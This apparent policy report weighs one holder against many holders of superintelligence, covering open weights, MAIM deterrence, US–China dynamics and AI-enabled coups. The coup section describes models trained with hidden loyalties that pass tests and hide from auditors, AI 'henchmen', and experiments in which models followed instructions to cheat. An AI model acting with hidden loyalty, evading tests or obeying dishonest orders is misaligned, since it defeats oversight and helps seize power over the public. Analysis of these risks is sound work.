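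Amodei (2026) fears in *Our position on open-weights models* that attackers have the advantage in biology because defences take years to develop and distribute. This is a judgement rather than a measurement. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks modelled on making a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI help and 7 per cent of those with only the internet completed the core tasks, so AI gave no clear advantage. Models have improved greatly since then, and the trial did not test whether AI helps people who make vaccines or detect outbreaks.

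The evidence doesn't yet show that AI favours attackers in either field overall. It also gives little reason to expect the balance to stay the same when models become superintelligent.

### The case for many holders

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist whose family lived under a dictatorship in Egypt, argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI. He says that competition between several closed laboratories is already much safer than having only one, and that open-weight models add protection. He wants developers to check their AIs using other developers' AIs. If one company's model has learned to deceive its overseers, a model with different training might detect it.

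With several holders, a single mistake is also less likely to affect everyone. Buterin's example is the Covid pandemic, when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. Countries and scientists who disagreed could act on their own judgement. If one institution had controlled every response, its error would have affected all of them. The same applies to values, because people who reject one society's moral or religious views can point to other societies that live differently.

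A group of roughly equal powers also has everyday reasons to behave well that a monopolist lacks, since each needs the others to trade, cooperate and keep their promises. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026), Buterin objected to plans in which trustworthy people build powerful AI first so that they have time to make it safe. He argued that the careful version of this plan is almost the same as the openly nationalist one, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". Other countries are unlikely to share that belief.

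In July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American ones, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models to open-source software, which anyone can study and improve. Such software now supports most of the internet, and the American military uses it too.

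Open models can also reduce dependence on a few suppliers. Three providers account for about 88 per cent of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). A supplier or a government can cut off a customer who rents access, but not one who already has the weights. For this reason, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes open models as essential for activists who oppose authoritarian governments.

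Many people in this debate have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, the World Economic Forum's author works for the AI company Reflection, and Anthropic earns its revenue from closed models. These interests are a reason to look at the arguments rather than count signatures, though they do not make any of these parties wrong.

The main weakness of the case for open weights is that open models lag behind closed ones. In October 2026, the eight most capable models on one widely used ranking were all closed. A model a few months behind may be good enough to repair software or advise an activist, but Buterin's defences require the second-best AI to be nearly as strong as the best. If AI research accelerates, a gap of a few months could leave everyone but the leader helpless. Open weights would then spread dangerous capabilities without creating a balance of power.

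On the other hand, the same gap makes current open models less dangerous. danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open models, argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that these models are not capable enough to start improving themselves, and that smaller developers lack the computing power to make them do so. On this view, the urgent danger is the most advanced research inside the leading companies, which a ban on open models would not affect.

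Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Many AI researchers believe this, so they think each additional holder adds another chance for a system to escape control. Rivals' AIs could help to catch such a system, but not if they share its flaw or cooperate with it against their owners. Much of the disagreement about the right number of holders therefore comes from differing estimates of how likely loss of control is.

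### Competition could push people out of decisions

Even if several holders avoided war and misuse, competition between them could leave people powerless. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. Pay for labour accounts for about 60 per cent of American output, and consumer spending for about 70 per cent. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can protest, resign or refuse orders.

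AI could gradually remove this dependence. A company that requires human approval for every decision would lose business to a faster competitor that does not. A state that keeps people in charge of its economy and army could fall behind a rival that hands both over to AI. Voters might still hold elections while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and ran the police. Kulveit and his co-authors compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments need less from their citizens and have less reason to listen to them.

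In the milder version of this future, people remain wealthy but lose their influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a chip shortage or an effective ban could interrupt it.

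A monopoly would remove the pressure from rival states to replace people with AI, but not the other temptations to do so that Kulveit and colleagues describe. AI administrators would still be cheaper than human ones, and a ruler might prefer them because they do not build up power of their own or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Competition between states has also helped ordinary people, because governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers paid for schools and extended political rights. A government with no rivals and an AI workforce would have neither need. Gradual disempowerment is therefore an argument for keeping people in important roles, but only a weak argument for having one holder.

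### Choices that nobody can reverse

It is easier to add holders of superintelligence later than to remove them. A company can screen requests to a closed model and shut down a suspicious account, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. Amodei opposes a ban on open models but wants developers to test them for dangerous abilities. Those tests would have to happen before release, because finding a dangerous ability afterwards would be too late.

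While people are still unsure whether attack or defence will win, there is good reason to delay a release, because waiting a year means losing a year of benefits, while a premature release could leave the world permanently exposed to a weapon with no defence. A monopoly calls for the same caution, because a holder strong enough to stop every rival might never give up that power, and nobody else could take it away.

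Preventing wide proliferation does not require a monopoly. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aimed to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, while each kept thousands of warheads for use against the other. Two or three holders of superintelligence could similarly agree to keep it from everyone else. That would prevent much of the misuse that Bostrom fears and leave each holder with a rival able to check it, as long as they avoided war among themselves.

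## How would China and other states respond to an American monopoly?

When the superpowers signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, each had an arsenal that the other could not destroy. An American monopoly on superintelligence would put China in a much weaker position than either superpower was in then. Its leaders would see the United States approaching a lead that China might never make up, and they would still have nuclear weapons, spies and hackers to use before the United States got there.

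Governments have had to decide before whether to use force to stop a rival from getting a powerful weapon. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied how to stop China from getting the atomic bomb, by force or sabotage if necessary, and sounded out Moscow about acting together. President Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its bomb the next month. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

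Suppose Chinese leaders count permanent American domination as a loss of 100 (all the numbers here are invented). They think the American project has a chance *p* of causing it, and that an attack has a chance *q* of preventing it. The attack is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × 100 is greater than the loss they expect from attacking, including any retaliation. Covert sabotage with an expected loss of 5 and a one-in-five chance of working is worthwhile once *p* passes 25 per cent. A missile strike with an expected loss of 30 and a one-in-two chance of working is worthwhile only if *p* is above 60 per cent. If they expected nuclear retaliation and counted it as a loss of more than 100, no value of *p* would justify the strike.

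Washington could influence these numbers. If it protected its data centres well enough that a strike had only a 30 per cent chance of working, the strike would not be worthwhile even at a *p* of 90 per cent. A believable promise to leave China alone would make American domination look less terrible. But if the protection took a year to build, China would have a reason to strike before the work was finished. Announcing a national project to win permanent supremacy would also raise *p* immediately.

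### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known account of how rivals would respond is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that states will deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

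They argue that a rival that builds superintelligence can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and that if it loses control, everyone is in danger, including countries that had no part in the project. Because their survival is at stake either way, other states will try to disable the project before it is finished. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in Time, makes the same point with the roles reversed. If China were close to a monopoly, the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, so Americans should expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to do the same to them.

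States would have a ladder of responses, from the mildest to the most violent:

1. They spy on the project to learn how far it has got.
2. They sabotage it covertly, for instance by having an insider tamper with the training data or by quietly degrading a training run.
3. They launch open cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or the power plants that supply them.
4. They strike the data centres physically.
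5. They threaten targets unrelated to AI and widen the conflict.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the lower steps would probably be enough. They want governments to tell each other in advance what would trigger each step, so that a first act of sabotage looks like a warning rather than the start of a war. They also want data centres built away from cities, to limit deaths if a state ever took the fourth step.

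*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a Manhattan Project for AI because it assumes that rivals would accept permanent inferiority or the risk of extinction without trying to stop the project. A project meant to make the United States safe could therefore provoke an attack. The paper opposes a bid for sole control, but it supports keeping the country competitive in AI and keeping dangerous systems and chips away from terrorists.

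### Would the threat work?

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), responded within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warning that mutual threats of sabotage could be highly unstable. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, later replied to them and to other critics. The two sides disagree mainly about whether rivals could detect the danger in advance, agree on what counts as danger, and do anything about it.

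A state can sabotage a project at the right moment only if it knows how far the project has got. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder to know than MAIM's supporters admit. The RAND researchers feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and misread what it saw. Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), answer that bad information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that most laboratories are so poorly protected that a capable state can already spy on them, and that countries could later agree to data centre inspections and checks on chip locations.

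A US monopoly would undermine that reply. Its supporters want security that could keep out the best Chinese spies. If they got it, China could no longer see what the project was doing just when it had most to fear, and Chinese leaders might assume the worst.

Rehman and his colleagues also saw no obvious threshold that would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting one at an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously instead of just helping people do it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that this might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think most projections put it at months to years. They also say red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could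 bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid.

A vague red line works less well for AI research than for power grids, because everybody notices a blackout. Laboratories hand over their research to AI one task at a time, so no particular day marks the change from help to autonomy. Developers in both countries are moving toward autonomous research. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If both countries crossed the proposed red line within the same few months, each would have grounds to sabotage the other.

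Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier training is exposed to sabotage, because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. They add that the supply of the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. Both positions can be true, because damaging a power supply might delay one enormous training run but could not destroy a national AI industry. The owner would also keep copies of the weights elsewhere, so it would lose time and equipment but not the model.

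A threat also has to be believable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless computing, especially while many politicians dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk to avoid permanent defeat. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to end in war.

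Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues observed that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival has sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to finish first, particularly if a finished superintelligence could block any later attack. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, because they do not believe that a state would race at all costs if it expected a strong response. They argue that MAIM would be useful even if one state did race, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else. In that case MAIM could slow an American project without persuading Washington to stop it.

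Mazarr's deeper objection is that Cold War nuclear deterrence became stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being able to do so. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and make their societies and data centres hard to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over an all-out race.

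One school regards well-protected data centres as a source of stability, while the other warns that protecting them too heavily could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Which is right probably depends on who has the protection. If the United States and China have similar systems and both protect them, neither can gain much by attacking first. Under an American monopoly, only the United States would have such systems to protect, and China would have a last chance to act before the protection was complete.

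Mazarr's plan depends on the prediction that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country mastery over the others. Gradual progress would make a preventive war less tempting but would also weaken the military case for a monopoly, since a small lead would not be decisive. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that one country would gain a decisive advantage while the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could grow enormously once AI does the research.

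### The Manhattan trap

Many arguments for racing to build superintelligence rely on the assumptions that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that these same assumptions make a race self-defeating. A rational state would have reason to attack before its rival gained such an advantage, so a race raises the risk of a great-power war. A system powerful enough to defeat another superpower could also escape its makers' control, and whoever commanded it could overpower a democracy's institutions.

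They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint and races only if it fears that the other will. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises of restraint are worthless without enforcement. The table uses invented values to show the payoff to one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
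|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 60 | 10 |
| This country races | 100 × chance of success | 20 |

A country that races succeeds only if it avoids a war, keeps control of the system and remains a democracy. If the chances of these are 70, 70 and 80 per cent, and independent, its chance of success is about 39 per cent. Racing while its rival holds back is then worth 39, less than the 60 from mutual restraint, so the country should hold back if it thinks there is at least about a one in three chance that its rival will too. But if the three chances are 95, 95 and 90 per cent, racing while its rival holds back is worth 81, and the country does better by racing whatever its rival does.

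The paper's conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous the race is. Someone who is optimistic about controlling AI can accept that the winner would gain a decisive advantage and that states are rational, and still think they face a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections would help in the trust dilemma by giving each side reason to believe that the other is holding back. They could also help in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if cheating were penalized.

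Aschenbrenner cannot rely on China failing to understand what is at stake until it is too late to respond, which would be another way out of the trap. *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, warns against counting China out and says it will have a clear path to competing once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". A public American crash programme would probably alert the Party to the stakes.

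### The case for an American lead

Aschenbrenner thinks a world without an American lead would be much worse than a tense race. An authoritarian state with superintelligence could conquer other countries and control its own people completely, while a democratic lead would leave time for safety. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei similarly feared that AI could give a government autonomous weapons, total surveillance and highly effective propaganda. He worried most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already has a high-tech surveillance state. He wanted to deny it advanced chips and use AI to strengthen the defences of democracies.

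Amodei also doubted that nuclear weapons would protect a country that had fallen behind, since powerful AI might find its submarines or interfere with its launch systems. If so, a Chinese lead would threaten the United States even if the American arsenal were intact. In September 2026 he called for slowing AI development without letting China take the lead, according to BBC Mundo's *China rechaza la idea de que está en una “competencia maliciosa”*.

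A country that stops alone gives its rival a chance to overtake it, and critics of racing have no complete answer to this. But Rendall and his co-authors identify several gaps in Aschenbrenner's argument for racing. He does not make clear how the United States would reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, or how it would then make Beijing accept its terms without unacceptable losses. An American lead also protects people from tyranny only if nobody uses it to establish one at home. And he assumes that Washington would use part of its lead to work on safety, though the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

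The reasons for wanting democracies to stay ahead do not necessarily support a monopoly. If the United States is ahead but China has capable systems of its own, Chinese leaders can still hope to defend themselves and catch up, a hope that a monopoly would take away. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If he is right, a Chinese lead would be less dangerous than Amodei fears, but the United States would also gain less from its own lead.

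### How does China steer its AI companies?

China's AI industry also consists of competing companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent. The state guides them with regulation, money and access to chips. Since 2023 companies have had to register most public chatbots with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment that includes checks on political content. State funds invest in chipmakers and AI developers. In 2025 regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips, which helped Chinese suppliers. Beijing can therefore give companies orders that Washington might need a court's approval to give.

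China has so far used much of this power to spread AI through its economy. A government plan from August 2025, "AI Plus", called for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this focus partly to Beijing's policy and partly to constraints on the industry, which lead Chinese developers to compete in different ways from American ones. Mazarr reports that most Chinese experts consider applying AI and developing open models at least as important as having the most capable system.

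Rendall and his colleagues find no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They note that neither China nor the United States has adopted the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the claim that China is racing comes almost entirely from people linked to the United States, many of them in an industry that benefits from it. But their evidence is public behaviour, which would not reveal a secret programme.

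Chinese companies have also become more ambitious. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs, who has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If that is right, they could still develop superintelligence without aiming for it, because a company that automates its AI research for ordinary commercial reasons would also be using AI to build better AI.

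China might centralise if the United States did, as it has done before when a stronger power shut it out. In 1959 the Soviet Union refused to give China a promised sample of an atomic bomb. China then built its own under tight state direction and tested it five years later, despite poverty and famine. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to apply the "new whole-nation system" to AI. This is the Party's term for concentrating national resources on a strategic goal.

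The Party also has a domestic reason to take over. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, writes that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. A private company with superintelligence could threaten that control whatever the Americans did. But a merger would end the competition that has helped Chinese laboratories improve quickly, and chips would still be scarce. China might begin by giving most of the available chips to one or two favoured companies and putting officials inside them.

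A Chinese state project would probably stop publishing its best model weights. That would slow the spread of dangerous systems to everyone else, but it would also make Chinese progress much harder to see. If the United States started its project because of a race that China had not entered, it could create the secretive competitor that the project's supporters feared.

### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

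Chinese public statements in 2025 and 2026 repeat three claims: AI is dangerous, no country should monopolise it, and China will not slow down on American terms. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation.

The strongest rejection of an American monopoly came from outside the government. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a meeting in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reported. He said China would strengthen its own position and that its open-source AI could help challenge American dominance, but he did not mention sabotage. A few days later the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called on Washington to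 manage the risks with China and said AI is not a "monopoly of great powers", according to AsiaOne's *AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says* (2026).

Those comments came during the debate over Amodei's call for a slowdown. China's minister of state security published an essay that weekend listing six main risks of AI, including a threat to the political regime's security. Beijing still rejected American calls to slow development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Experts quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, argued that whoever wins the race will still face the same dangers. Trump had said the day before that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

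Some Chinese warnings about superintelligence resemble those of Western researchers. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that people might be unable to understand or control such a system, and that safety should come first. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described policymakers preparing for some of the dangers that worry Anthropic's staff. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has goals contrary to human expectations and threatens human survival. Jacquesthibs cites Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, who called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The article did not propose slowing down, and some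 readers took it as the journal's own opinion.

Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both men wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

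Public statements are weak evidence of what a government would do in a crisis. China gives up little by calling for AI to be shared while it is behind, and it might stop if it took the lead. But the warnings about loss of control give Beijing a second reason to oppose an American project. Even a Chinese leader who believed American promises about peaceful intentions could fear that the Americans would lose control of what they built.

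### Allies and smaller states

Russia might react more dangerously than China because it has a large nuclear arsenal and little prospect of building superintelligence itself. Few discussions of a two-country race consider a third state in this position. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a state might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading systems. Rendall and his colleagues add that a weakening power could be tempted to let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

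America's allies would have no reason to attack, but they would depend on Washington for their defence, much of their science and perhaps most of their economy. They experienced a milder form of this dependence in June 2026, when their citizens lost Fable 5 for 19 days because of an American order that their governments had no vote on. If a country's hospitals or air defences came to rely on superintelligence, a similar order could shut them down.

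Allies would also share the danger of an accident without being able to inspect the project. Hendrycks and Khoja think even friendly governments would be gravely concerned if one state began a fully automated cycle of AI research. A small country that could never afford its own system might benefit from accepting the share of the benefits that Aschenbrenner wants to offer, but it would need confidence that every future president and Congress would honour the offer.

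Some allies would have leverage over a US monopoly. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean firms supply much of the specialised memory they need. A US monopoly could not last long without these suppliers, so their governments could ask for access, inspection rights or a vote in return for continued supply. Washington could press Taiwan and South Korea in turn, since both rely on American military protection.

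Other countries may try to avoid depending on either superpower. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies on AI so they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. France similarly developed its own nuclear bomb, which it tested in 1960, partly because Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris.

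For countries without the money to do this, Chinese open-weight models are the obvious alternative, because the United States can't switch them off. The more tightly the United States restricted its systems, the more attractive those models would become, even if they were several months behind. To maintain a strict monopoly, the United States would have to take that choice away too, which would mean enforcing its rules on friendly countries as well as on China.

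## Could the people in charge of superintelligence use it to seize power?

A US government strong enough to deny its allies a choice of AI would have the same power over Americans, who would depend on the goodwill of whoever directed the system. This is the main objection to a monopoly, because better management cannot remove it. A monopolist can make theft less likely by guarding the weights, and accidents less likely by testing more, but it cannot stop concentrating power without giving up the monopoly. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, lost a war or lost the army's support, but one backed by superintelligence might never end.

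### Why rulers have needed other people

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and all 190 present voted to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it. Many of the soldiers had moved slowly or avoided using force. Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had disobeyed. Yoon denied giving the order. In Moscow in August 1991, a KGB commando unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

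Soldiers do not always refuse. In 1989 one general would not lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but other commanders obeyed. Still, a ruler who plans something illegal has to guess how many people will go along with it, and that uncertainty has probably prevented many attempts.

Civilians can refuse too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and the company did not renew it.

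American law backs up this check. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked in her dissent what would happen if a president ordered Seal Team Six, a Navy commando unit, to assassinate a rival. Lawfare notes that members of the military would have a legal duty to refuse even if the president were immune, and quotes the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who called the threat of prosecuting subordinates "a very powerful check". A president can weaken that check by promising pardons for federal crimes, but subordinates would have to trust the promise.

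An AI system has no career, family or prison sentence to worry about. The Lawfare article uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that would break the law whenever doing so helped the person they served. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people and AI models acted on behalf of someone who could profit from false reports. When told simply to cheat, the models obeyed more often than the people did. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The models are now old and the stakes were small, but this is one of the few direct comparisons of how readily people and machines refuse dishonest instructions.

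### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, is the standard account of this danger. It argues that if AI surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for taking power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, one person or a small group could use it to stage a coup, even in an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors.

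One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. If drones and robots replace soldiers, and AI agents replace officials, whoever instructs them no longer has to persuade anyone to cooperate. The armed forces are the main concern. Generals will probably be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but fear of falling behind a rival could lead them to adopt these weapons before safeguards are in place. A plotter would not need to control every unit, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. A loyal AI workforce would also help a ruler stay in power afterwards, because a general strike has little effect when machines do the work.

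Another danger is hidden loyalty. Someone who controls a system's training could make it secretly loyal to them while it appeared to serve the public. Such a system would behave normally in tests and act on its real loyalty only when it had the opportunity. Because AI increasingly helps to build AI, one compromised generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, until it reached systems that the army or the civil service relied on. If AI replaced the hundreds of people who might now notice something odd during training, perhaps nobody would notice it.

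The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest models, which a leader might claim that security requires. They would then have the equivalent of millions of expert strategists, lawyers and hackers, while opponents had only human advisers or weaker AI. Exclusive access also worsens the other two dangers by helping a plotter hide a model's loyalty from auditors and work out which institutions to automate first.

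Attempting such a coup would also increase the risk of losing control of AI. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to supervise them at the same time. If those systems had aims of their own, this would be their best opportunity to pursue them. Forethought opposes centralisation partly because it considers AI takeover unlikely, but someone more worried about AI than about people may also have reason to oppose it, because a government project that made coups easier could make AI takeover easier too.

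### Who would be best placed to try?

A head of state, the director of a government project and a company's chief executive would each have different opportunities.

| | Loyal AI workforce | Hidden loyalties | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Very dangerous: already commands the army and civil service | Needs help from people who train the models | Weak while companies compete, strong under a monopoly |
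| Project director | Controls the project's AI staff but no army | Very dangerous: supervises training | Strong, unless others in government use the same models |
| Chief executive | Controls the company's AI staff but no army | Very dangerous: supervises training of models that the government may buy | Strong inside the company, but rivals have similar models |

A company's chief executive has no army but might gain control of one if it bought the company's AI and that AI was secretly loyal to the executive. A president already has the army but would normally need technical help to corrupt a model. Under a state monopoly, the president appoints the project's director, so the weapons, the models and the people who inspect the models are all under one chain of command. If the president and the director conspired, they would have everything listed in the table.

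Centralisation clearly worsens exclusive access, because no competitor has a comparable system. It also makes hidden loyalties more dangerous. An army that buys AI from three developers can use one developer's models to examine another's, and a compromised model would control only part of its forces. Centralisation matters less for the loyal workforce, since a president could fill the army with obedient machines from several suppliers. That risk depends more on whether the suppliers could refuse. Anthropic refused to drop two of its restrictions when the Pentagon demanded it, but the government could replace the director of its own project for refusing.

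On the other hand, a merger would leave fewer people in a position to seize power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three chief executives and the president each have a 5 per cent chance of attempting a coup, and that each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success because others have comparable AI. The total risk is about 2 per cent. Under a monopoly, only the president and the project director could make an attempt. If each still had a 5 per cent chance of trying, but a 40 per cent chance of success, the total risk would be about 4 per cent. Centralisation is safer in this example only if the chance of success stays below 20 per cent, double the original figure. The calculation assumes that the same kind of person would hold each job, though a post with that much power would attract people who want power.

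Commercial incentives provide some protection against exclusive access. Frontier companies want to sell a model widely because they have only a few months to recover the enormous cost of training it before competitors catch up. Dean W. Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted by Willison (2026), made this point in June, when the government was limiting access to about 100 organisations. He said nobody builds $100 billion data centres for so few customers. A project funded by Congress would not need customers, so it would lack this protection.

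### Do courts, Congress and elections work on a secret project?

Supporters of a state project reply that the US government has courts, Congress, inspectors and elections to restrain it, while a private leader may face only a board. Boards can be weak. OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he was reinstated. A founder with special voting shares may be impossible to dismiss.

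Companies also operate under a government that can investigate them, sue them and send in the police. A state project would have no such authority above it, so restraining it would depend on how well the branches of government could check one another. Secrecy and speed make that harder.

Congress paid for the Manhattan Project, but almost none of its members knew what they were paying for. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington state. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to stop asking. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Congress now has permanent intelligence committees, but the law lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight lawmakers.

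Courts have a similar difficulty, because someone has to bring a case. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the people suing could not prove that the government had monitored them. A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, which a secret court had approved for years. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection. The courts did eventually act, but only after someone broke the rules on secrecy, and a project staffed mostly by AI might have nobody who would do that.

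Inspectors general look for abuses inside each executive department. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge ruled eight months later that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The executive can also keep the results of AI testing from the public. *AI #172* (thezvi, June 2026) noted that the government had told CAISI, its own AI testing centre, to stop publishing evaluations. Testers who report only to the executive may still detect a dangerous model, but they cannot warn anyone else that the executive is misusing it.

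The Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills within two months, partly because the companies sued and Truman, according to the Court's records, promptly reported the seizure to Congress. Anthropic won a temporary order against the Pentagon less than three weeks after suing, but the judge did not decide the case until late August, more than five months after it began. If AI research began to make a year's progress every month, three weeks would produce roughly eight months of progress at the old pace, and five months would produce five years. The technology in dispute could be obsolete before the judge made a final decision, and its owner might no longer need to obey the ruling.

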